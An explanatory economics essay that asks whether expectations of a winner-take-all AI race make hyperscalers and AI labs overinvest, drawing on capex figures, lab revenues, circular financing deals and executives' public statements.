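# Winner-take-all expectations and overinvestment in the commercial AI race

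## What would it mean for a race to cause overinvestment?

Since 2023 a small group of American technology companies has sharply raised its spending on data centres, chips and power equipment for artificial intelligence (AI). The five largest spenders had a combined capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets) of $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the forecast for 2026 at about twice that. AI earns these companies far less than they spend on it. A common explanation for the spending is that their leaders see AI as a race with very few winners. On this view, the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, will capture most of its value, so companies would rather risk overpaying than be late.

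The explanation often comes with the criticism that the race makes companies invest too much. That criticism is hard to judge without saying how much investment would be enough, and for whom.

### Who is spending, and on what

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle do most of the buying. They are the main hyperscalers, companies that run the largest amounts of computing capacity, partly for their own products and partly to rent out. Their customers include AI laboratories (labs) such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is building the most advanced models. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The labs lead in models and sell little computing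 power or infrastructure, though they are now building capacity in both through partnerships. The hyperscalers work in most of the layers, so a lab may rent its computers from a company that competes with it.

By a rule of thumb in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), about a quarter of the cost of a new data centre goes on the building and three quarters on the equipment inside. Much of the equipment money ends up with the chipmaker Nvidia, which has already profited from the boom, whatever its customers eventually gain. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026.

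The hyperscalers used to pay for most of their investment with cash from their businesses, but investors now supply a growing share of the money. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a shift towards bonds, leases and private credit (loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers). By the start of 2026, AI-related companies owed private credit funds more than $200 billion.

### The stake

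In a winner-take-all contest, the first or best firm gets the whole prize. In a winner-take-most contest, one or a few leaders get most of the value and the rest share what remains. Frost and colleagues point to research on innovative industries that fits the second pattern: firms first compete hard *for* the market rather than *in* it, then many leave and a few large ones remain.

Spending depends on the stake, which is the difference between what a firm gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. In a $100 billion market with two firms, the stake is zero if they will split the market equally whatever happens, $40 billion if the leader will get $70 billion and the other firm $30 billion, and $100 billion if the leader will get everything. The stake changes with how the firms expect the market to be divided, even though the market's size stays the same.

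A firm's incentive to invest also depends on what would happen to its existing business. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the economics of innovation, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests minus the profit it would earn if it did not. The profit it would earn without investing depends on its rivals. Suppose an established firm has an old business worth $30 billion, and a new product worth $100 billion will make that business obsolete. If no one else can build the product, the firm gains only $70 billion by building it, because the new profit replaces the old. Kenneth Arrow used this "replacement effect" in 1962 to argue that a monopolist safe from competition has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive industry. If a rival will build the product anyway, the firm loses the $30 billion whether or not it invests, so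 its stake is the full $100 billion. If the old business would survive the firm's own victory but not a rival's, the stake rises to $130 billion, compared with $100 billion for a newcomer that has no existing business.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery built a 1982 model on this asymmetry. Their monopolist keeps its monopoly if it wins the new technology and becomes one competitor among others if it loses, so under some conditions it will outbid any newcomer. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, named the two forces in such races the "profit incentive", which is the prospect of a prize, and the "competitive threat", which is the prospect of losing to someone else. The threat can justify spending that the prize alone would not.

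*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a large firm that falls behind may not survive, whereas one that builds too much loses only money. This is plausible for a hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or cloud services, but much less plausible for OpenAI or Anthropic, which, as Goswami also observes, depend on outside funding. They might not survive a large enough financial loss either.

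### Three tests of "too much"

Present value is what a future sum is worth today after a discount for the wait and the risk: at 10% a year, $100 billion due in five years is worth about $62 billion now. With that in hand, the complaint that companies are investing too much can mean any of the following:

- Spending above current revenue: the companies spend more on AI this year than AI earns them this year.
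- Private overinvestment: a company spends more than it could reasonably expect to earn back, in present value, given what it knew at the time.
- Social overinvestment: the companies together spend more than the amount that gives society the greatest benefit net of cost.

Public warnings often don't make clear which of these is meant. According to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026), the BIS sees a long history of transformative technologies attracting more investment than near-term returns justify. That could be true even if every one of those investments eventually paid off handsomely.

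Each kind of excess can occur without the other two. The table gives three invented all-or-nothing projects that cost $10 billion each. The benefit to society includes the firm's own return, minus anything the firm takes from its rivals.

| Project | Firm's AI revenue this year | Expected return to the firm (present value) | Benefit to society (present value) | The only excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
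| A data centre still under construction | $0 | $14bn | $16bn | Spending above current revenue |
| An expansion that mostly benefits others | $12bn | $8bn | $15bn | Private overinvestment |
| A slightly faster version of a rival's service | $12bn | $14bn | $3bn | Social overinvestment |

A gap between spending and revenue is little evidence of overinvestment by itself, because railways and power stations also required spending before they opened and could earn anything. Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what the companies expect. They assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even in present value, and calculate that the companies must expect roughly a 2.7-fold rise in the productivity of the AI sector. The assumption rules out private overinvestment, so the result cannot count as evidence against it. Someone who finds a 2.7-fold rise implausible could take the same calculation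 as a sign that the companies are spending too much.

Testing for private overinvestment requires an estimate of returns. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a 2026 paper on whether AI is a financial bubble, proposes that each year's AI revenue should cover that year's share of the purchase price, the running costs and a return on the capital tied up. Suppose a data centre costs $40 billion, runs for $4 billion a year and must return 10% on capital. If the equipment lasts five years, the data centre needs $8 billion + $4 billion + $4 billion = $16 billion of revenue in its first year. If the equipment lasts three years, it needs about $21 billion, so whether the spending counts as overinvestment can depend on a guess about how fast chips become obsolete.

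The condition also counts only AI revenue, so it leaves out the existing business a company fears losing. Suppose a $30 billion business will vanish unless its owner spends $20 billion on AI to protect it. The owner should spend the money, since a net $10 billion is better than nothing. But the new data centres bring in no new revenue, and the shareholders end up $20 billion poorer than before the threat appeared. This is not private overinvestment by the definition above, because earning money back has to include losses avoided. Avoided losses are also a convenient excuse for a bad project. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* says that hyperscaler capex is partly defensive, but that defensive capex can still destroy value if the capacity earns too little.

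The fibre-optic cable that American telecoms companies laid during the dotcom boom is a rough historical example of the table's second row. Goswami cites estimates that 85–95% of the cable was unused at the peak. Many of the companies that built it went bankrupt, and later internet businesses grew by using the cheap capacity. Society gained even though the investors lost money, but whether they overinvested depends on what they could have known in 1999.

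Social overinvestment usually comes from business stealing, the part of a firm's gain that is only a transfer from its rivals. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that when a new firm causes existing ones to cut their output, its entry is worth more to itself than to society. *High Frequency Rentseeking* (2014), a post on the economics blog The Big Questions, compares an orange grove with a cable for high-speed share trading. A new grove slightly lowers the value of the old ones, but customers gain what the old growers lose. A slightly faster cable can destroy the value of the existing one, which moves money from one owner to the other with little benefit to anyone else. In a model of this trading race by Budish, Cramton and Shim, as summarised by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, some firms buy speed to exploit others' out-of-date prices and some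 buy it to protect themselves, while ordinary investors bear the cost.

Business stealing does not always make entry wasteful. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, an empirical study of American radio markets, notes that lower prices or more variety can offset it. A second AI model that halves the price for users is therefore less likely to be wasteful than one that reaches the same customers at the same price a month before a rival.

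### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms each spend $40 billion for an even chance of a prize worth $100 billion in present value. Each firm's expected profit is $10 billion (half of $100 billion, minus the $40 billion it spends), so it makes sense for both to enter. One will lose $40 billion and the other will gain $60 billion. If one firm alone would have reached the same result at the same time, society has spent $80 billion on something it could have had for $40 billion. Society has then overinvested, even though neither firm overinvested from its own point of view. The prize is still worth more than the combined spending, so showing that AI will repay its total cost would not rule out waste.

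The loser's $40 billion loss was one of two equally likely results of a good bet, so it does not prove that the investment was a mistake. A profit does not prove good judgement either. A firm that paid $60 billion for the same even chance would have lost $10 billion on average, but half the time it would have come out $40 billion ahead. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the rewards rise so steeply with an AI model's skill that firms invest as much as they can, and for most of them the investment does not pay off. Showing private overinvestment requires the odds and the prize as people could have judged them when they committed the money, which a list of bankruptcies does not provide.

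When both firms spend, they are in an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone. A firm that stays out gives up an expected $10 billion. Both would do better if each spent only $20 billion and the odds stayed the same, but each would then be tempted to spend a little more to improve its own odds. Goswami calls the AI build-out a Prisoner's Dilemma for this reason. Eiswert, writing for the asset manager T. Rowe Price, argues that aggressive investment is the hyperscalers' best strategy whatever their competitors do.

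That last claim is stronger than the example supports. If a third firm joined on the same terms, each firm would spend $40 billion for a one-in-three chance worth about $33 billion, so the third firm should stay out. Apple may be a real example of a large company staying out. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no increase in Apple's AI spending comparable to those at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

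Once the race is under way, a firm deciding whether to go on should ignore its sunk costs, meaning money it has already spent and can't recover. Suppose a firm has spent $40 billion and its chance of winning a $100 billion prize has fallen to one in five. It should still spend another $15 billion to stay in, because that chance is worth $20 billion. Firms can therefore rationally keep spending heavily long after the original bet has turned out badly.

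The claim that society pays twice assumes that the second firm added nothing. Suppose instead that each firm independently has a 50% chance of success. Society then has a 50% chance of getting the technology with one firm and a 75% chance with two, so the second firm's $40 billion buys 25 percentage points. If success is worth $100 billion to society, those points are worth $25 billion and the second effort is wasteful. If success is worth $200 billion, they are worth $50 billion and society is better off with both firms in the race.

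Duplicated spending on chips also wastes less of society's resources than the buyers pay, because much of the price is profit. Nvidia's net income in its latest quarter was 56% of its revenue, and that part of the price passes from its customers to its shareholders without using up labour or materials.

### The causal claim

To say that the race *causes* overinvestment is to make a comparison. The same companies, facing the same technology and the same total market, would spend less if they expected many firms to share it. The claim has four links:

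1. The companies' leaders expect AI to have one winner or very few.
2. That expectation raises the stake.
3. The higher stake raises spending.
4. The resulting spending exceeds one of the three benchmarks: current revenue, what the company could reasonably expect to earn back, or what is best for society.

Any of the links may fail. Leaders may be building because they expect AI to be very productive whoever wins, as the firms do in Wachter and Wachter's model, which has no race. Leaders may expect a single winner but also expect regulators to hold down its profits, which would keep the stake modest. Even a large stake raises spending only where spending changes the odds of winning. Gilbert describes patent-race models in which a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then carry on as if it had no rivals.

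Whether a race causes overinvestment depends on how much companies would have spent without it. Gilbert reports that most studies find research and development returns more to society than to the firms that pay for it, which suggests that companies left to themselves do too little. A race could then raise spending towards the best level for society before raising it past that level. Those studies concern research in general, and it is not clear that their findings apply to spending on data centres.

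The BIS has raised the possibility of the whole chain. In a news release accompanying its 2026 annual report, quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable*, it warned that competition for market leadership "may fuel over-investment". *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the boom as a winner-take-most contest in which investment is around 1.5 times the socially efficient level. Because the model assumes the contest, its result bears on the third and fourth links but doesn't show whether the people approving the spending believe in the first.

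## How much are the companies spending, and what does AI earn?

Companies publish their accounts, so spending above current revenue should be the easiest kind of excess to check. But they count capex in different ways and report AI revenue together with other revenue. AI firms also pay one another large sums, which can make the industry's sales look bigger than they are.

### Capital expenditure

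The five largest spenders' combined capex was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The table combines yearly figures from Wachter and Wachter with guidance that four of the companies gave in October 2026, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
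|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (without Oracle) | 1,090 |

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies other than Oracle spent about $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its guidance for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

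The 2027 column is much less certain than the rest. No company had given formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter built their estimates from signed contracts, leases and statements about future capacity. Amazon has since said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

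Published totals for the same year can differ by $100 billion or more, partly because they cover different firms. Wachter and Wachter leave out Elon Musk's xAI and four "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing capacity, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. The figures can also cover different periods. Microsoft's figure for 2025 covers the year to June 2025, while its $170 billion for 2026 covers the calendar year, so the growth between them spans eighteen months rather than twelve.

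Leases also complicate the capex figures. Meta's capex includes repayments on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, but it may not include the cost of buildings that someone else paid for and Meta rents. For example, Meta is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they open. The other $33 billion or so pays for capacity that Meta will use, but may never appear in its capex. Oracle's capex figure also leaves out chips that its customers supply.

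The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about 65% of the company's third-quarter capex ($51.1 billion of $78.7 billion). The rest includes warehouses and delivery.

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capital spending at 1.2% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecoms investment in the late 1990s. Their percentages are a little too high because they divide worldwide spending by American GDP. For comparison, US military spending in the Second World War reached roughly 40% of GDP.

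Aldasoro and colleagues estimate a smaller boom, counting only spending on data centres and electronics factories inside the United States. That spending was about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. On that measure, the boom was half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dotcom years, and Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to the economy. But their figures predate the near-doubling of capital spending in 2026.

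### What AI earns

Cloud revenue is the part of the hyperscalers' sales most closely tied to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

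Cloud revenue is only a rough measure of AI revenue because it includes ordinary storage and web hosting and leaves out whatever AI adds to advertising, which is how Meta makes most of its money. Total revenue is even less useful. Google's search business brought in $63.4 billion in the quarter, and most of that would have come in without the new data centres, unless AI rivals had taken the users first.

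OpenAI and Anthropic give a cleaner measure because they sell little besides AI. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that this loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares and notes that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

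Anthropic is larger and much closer to breaking even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes its figures from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The causes included $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

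Together the two labs had $27 billion of revenue in the quarter, while the four largest hyperscalers spent almost eight times as much on capex. A year earlier, the labs' combined revenue was about $5 billion and the hyperscalers spent more than twenty times as much. The gap in dollars has widened, but the labs' revenue has grown much faster than the capex. The comparison is rough because other companies also sell AI and some of the capex isn't for AI.

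The labs also count revenue differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the whole sale, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The difference matters a great deal for Anthropic, which made 48% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). It also explains why two figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) circulated in the autumn. OpenAI told investors that the figure was approaching $50 billion, but some of them had been using about $70 billion, after adjusting it to match Anthropic's method (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026).

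### Payments between AI firms

Adding the labs' revenue to the hyperscalers' cloud revenue would count some money twice. If a customer pays a lab $100, the lab pays a cloud company $55 for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 of that on chips, the three suppliers report $185 of revenue in total, but the customer has paid only $100. The $55 is realistic, since *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) finds that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from about twice its revenue a year before.

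Cloud companies earn some of their AI revenue from money that AI companies raised rather than earned from customers. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so outside funding has to cover much of its spending. When OpenAI uses that funding to rent computers, the cloud company records the payment as ordinary revenue. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors examined $34 billion of OpenAI's costs and found that close to half went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI.

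The same problem affects order backlogs, meaning work that customers have signed for but not yet received. *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Oracle's backlog reached $664 billion in September 2026. A few customers account for most of the industry's large contracts, so large backlogs are weaker evidence of demand than they appear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026) attributes $730 billion of signed computing contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic, counting optional amounts in full. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone is worth about $300 billion. If all of it is in the backlog, one loss-making customer makes up about 45% of Oracle's future orders.

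Contracts also differ in how firmly they bind the buyer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised three suppliers a combined minimum of about $276 billion, even if it doesn't use all the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms of most of its contracts.

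Anthropic's commitments total $895 billion over about two decades, equal to thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Most of that revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so it could fall quickly while its minimum payments stayed the same.

### How much revenue the equipment needs

Because the equipment lasts for several years, a fairer comparison is with the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their lifetime.

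Suppose $600 billion of the capex for 2026 is for AI, which is roughly the five companies' planned spending minus what they spent in 2022. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres. Applied to the whole $600 billion, that gives $390 billion of equipment and $210 billion of buildings. Let the buildings last 20 years, let running costs be 10% of the purchase price each year, and let investors require a 10% return. If revenue pays for everything in equal yearly amounts, as with a mortgage, the totals are:

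| Revenue needed each year, $ billions | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 90 | 157 |
| Buildings | 25 | 25 |
| Running costs | 60 | 60 |
| Total (rounded) | 175 | 240 |

The purchases of 2025 and 2027 will need revenue of their own on top of this.

At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year. If they kept growing at the same pace, a little under 50% a quarter, that annual rate would be close to $240 billion after two more quarters. Only the part of this revenue that the labs pay to data centre owners counts towards the totals in the table. The owners' earnings from their own AI products and other cloud customers also count.

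Which column is right depends on how long the chips stay profitable. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says five to six. Chris Brightman, who runs the investment firm Research Affiliates, thinks the real figure is about three years. In Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (2026), Brightman estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

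Brightman estimates that only about a third of the spending adds capacity and that the rest replaces obsolete equipment. A chip can become obsolete while it still works, because newer ones do far more computing with the same electricity. A data centre short of power may therefore do better to replace it.

The current shortage of computing capacity supports the companies' case for long chip lifetimes, because old chips can earn money for longer when customers will rent almost anything. Anthropic says that capacity rented at short notice costs it significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. But the companies are spending to end the shortage, and a chip bought in 2026 will reach its fourth year in a market with far more capacity. The companies also have an accounting reason to prefer long lifetimes. Spreading $390 billion over six years instead of three cuts the yearly charge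 in their accounts from $130 billion to $65 billion and raises their reported profits by the difference.

### From cash to debt

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had free cash flow of $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale.

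A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings, sell shares or borrow. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, borrowing suits the hyperscalers because they started with much less debt than other American companies, new shares would dilute existing shareholders, and loans let the companies spread the cost of a data centre over the years they use it. Oracle, which had less cash to start with, arranged a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 for its expansion.

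Much of the borrowing is hard to see from outside. Loans from private credit funds don't trade on public markets, and a company can keep debt off its own accounts by leasing from a separate company that does the borrowing. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations still to begin. Although these commitments aren't loans, the companies will have to pay them even if AI revenue disappoints.

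Private lenders charged AI-related companies about 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that such similar rates contradict the high share prices of AI companies, so either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. But both groups could be right. Lenders care mainly about whether a company will repay, while shareholders also gain if it does very well, and an AI company could have an ordinary chance of default and an unusually large chance of enormous profits.

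### How a circular deal works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buying from it. Amazon's deal with Anthropic is one of the largest examples. EconoTimes reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. Amazon pays for shares, Anthropic uses cash from Amazon and others to rent computers, and Amazon records the rent as cloud revenue.

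Amazon can also record a gain when Anthropic's shares become more valuable. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded such a gain, of $16.8 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. The gain raised Amazon's reported profit but brought in no cash to pay for data centres.

The economist Dean Baker argues in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026) that a substantial portion of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google comes directly or indirectly from those two companies. The $18 billion directly from Amazon would cover only about 16% of the minimum Anthropic owes it, and Anthropic now takes in almost that much from customers every quarter. Baker thinks backing from such large companies also persuaded other investors to put money in, but this indirect contribution is harder to measure.

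Circular deals also concentrate risk. If Anthropic ran into financial trouble, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake in Anthropic at the same time, and be left with data centres built for orders that never came.

Some suppliers also lend to their customers. The chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash rent for chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. This lets Anthropic get the chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but Broadcom takes the risk that Anthropic never earns that revenue.

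## Do the people who approve the spending expect one winner?

A chief executive can fear being late to AI without thinking that one company will win it. Public statements about the race tend to run together three beliefs:

- The first company to reach AGI will take nearly everything.
- A few companies will dominate, and nobody else will be able to catch them.
- A company that lags will lose the business it already has.

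A company that believes there will be a single winner expects to gain almost nothing by coming second, so even a slightly better chance of being first may be worth a great deal to it. If it expects a few winners, it only has to be one of them and can let someone else lead. A company that fears for its existing business can justify heavy spending even if AI turns out to be a cheap commodity.

### The fear of being late

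On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, a Barclays analyst asked whether the cloud companies might have built too much by the following year, and what return they expected. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here".

Pichai's reasons had little to do with winning a race. He said that AI would improve Search, YouTube and the cloud business, and that if Alphabet built too much, the equipment was long-lasting and could be put to other uses. A monopolist with growing demand could make the same argument. Pichai did add that failing to invest "to be at the front" had much more significant downsides, but he didn't say what they were. Earlier in the call, he said that the leading models were "all kind of converging" in their basic capabilities and that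 the next wave of work was building products on top of them, which suggests that he didn't expect one model to win everything. His remarks fit better with a fear of losing Alphabet's existing products to a rival, although he never said that would happen.

When Pichai spoke, Alphabet's capex was $13 billion a quarter. By the third quarter of 2026 it was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. A surplus four times as large would be much harder to put to other uses, so his 2024 remark is a poor guide to what Alphabet's leaders think of the risk now.

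Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and controls most of its votes, made a similar argument in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath on 18 September 2025 (*Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). Misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, he said, but "the risk is higher on the other side". If Meta built slowly and superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people) came sooner than expected, he said, Meta would be "out of position" on what he thought would be the most important technology in history (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*).

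The spending Zuckerberg described works like insurance, so whether it makes sense depends on the size and probability of the loss it would prevent. Suppose the extra capacity costs $200 billion and is worthless unless superintelligence comes early. If the chance of that is 50%, the spending makes sense if being out of position would cost Meta more than $400 billion. If the chance is 10%, the loss has to be more than $2 trillion. Pichai's point about other uses lowers these thresholds. If ordinary business would recover half the cost whatever happened, the loss at 10% would only have to exceed $1 trillion. Zuckerberg gave neither a probability nor a loss. He also didn't say that one company would take the whole prize, and he limited the argument to "a company like Meta".

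His couple of hundred billion dollars was a large share of the planned total. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had committed to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, although Meta's finance chief said this figure also covered domestic operations and new hires.

### Leaders that nobody can catch

Anthropic has come closer to predicting that the leaders will stay ahead permanently. In the spring of 2023, it was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and the news site TechCrunch obtained the document it was showing investors. In that document, quoted by AIwire (2023), Anthropic said it believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It also told investors that such models could begin to automate large portions of the economy.

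Anthropic wrote "companies", so it was predicting a small group of winners rather than one. Its use of "anyone" is less clear. If it meant newcomers, it was claiming only that the existing labs would soon be safe from new competition. If it meant the other labs too, then a lab with the fifth-best model in 2026 would be unable to catch up. Investors had a reason to invest soon under either reading.

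In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. They said that this had not yet happened but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. A lab that got there first could use its better model to speed up its research and extend its lead. Anthropic filed a prospectus that October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the core business plan in it as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Of the statements here, this is the closest to a belief in a single winner, although a company can lose to several rivals at once.

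Anthropic's conditions for slowing down also suggest it fears losing its place. According to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause in AI development only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. A company would ask for this if it thought pausing alone meant falling permanently behind. But it might also ask because it thought a lone pause would do nothing for safety, a reason that doesn't depend on how the market divides.

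The two reasons can merge inside a company. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in the second half of 2026. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh found that any decision that risked falling behind needed a very strong justification. Zarkesh attributes this to altruism, because employees who believe that Anthropic will handle AGI better than its competitors have a moral reason to keep it ahead.

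If that is right, Anthropic has more than money at stake. A lab could want to be first even if the leader earned no more than anyone else, and estimates of profit wouldn't show how much it was willing to spend. Zarkesh's account is first-hand, but it comes from a critic and is more about decisions in general than any particular budget.

Zuckerberg has made an argument about power too. On 10 August 2026 he published an essay warning against the concentration of superintelligence in a few companies, institutions or governments. Most other labs build for large institutions, he wrote, so "if those labs lead, then the balance of power will favor larger institutions" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He clearly thinks it matters who leads. Yet on the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-source model that anyone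 can run on a personal computer. Someone who expected Meta to own the whole market would be unlikely to give its models away. Giving them away makes more sense for a company that makes its money from advertising and has struggled to keep up with the other labs, because free models push down the price of what those labs sell.

### Caution, and customers who are already waiting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against spending as much as possible on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. If he bought enough computing capacity for $1 trillion of revenue and the revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The blog post *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes him and says that companies spending three times as much as Anthropic must believe they have found such a hedge.

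Companies like Meta can absorb losses with the profit from their other businesses. Meta could waste $200 billion and survive, while in Amodei's example, Anthropic would fail if its revenue came in 20% below the forecast. Amodei and Zuckerberg could agree completely about the size of the prize and still choose very different budgets, so the amount a company spends doesn't by itself show what its executives believe.

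Anthropic's contracts are roughly in line with Amodei's caution. It has promised three cloud suppliers minimum payments of $276 billion, or about $28 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at nearly $70 billion a year. That leaves much more room for error than his example did, although Anthropic has other commitments. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. A company convinced that only first place counts might have spent more of that money, if enough capacity was for sale.

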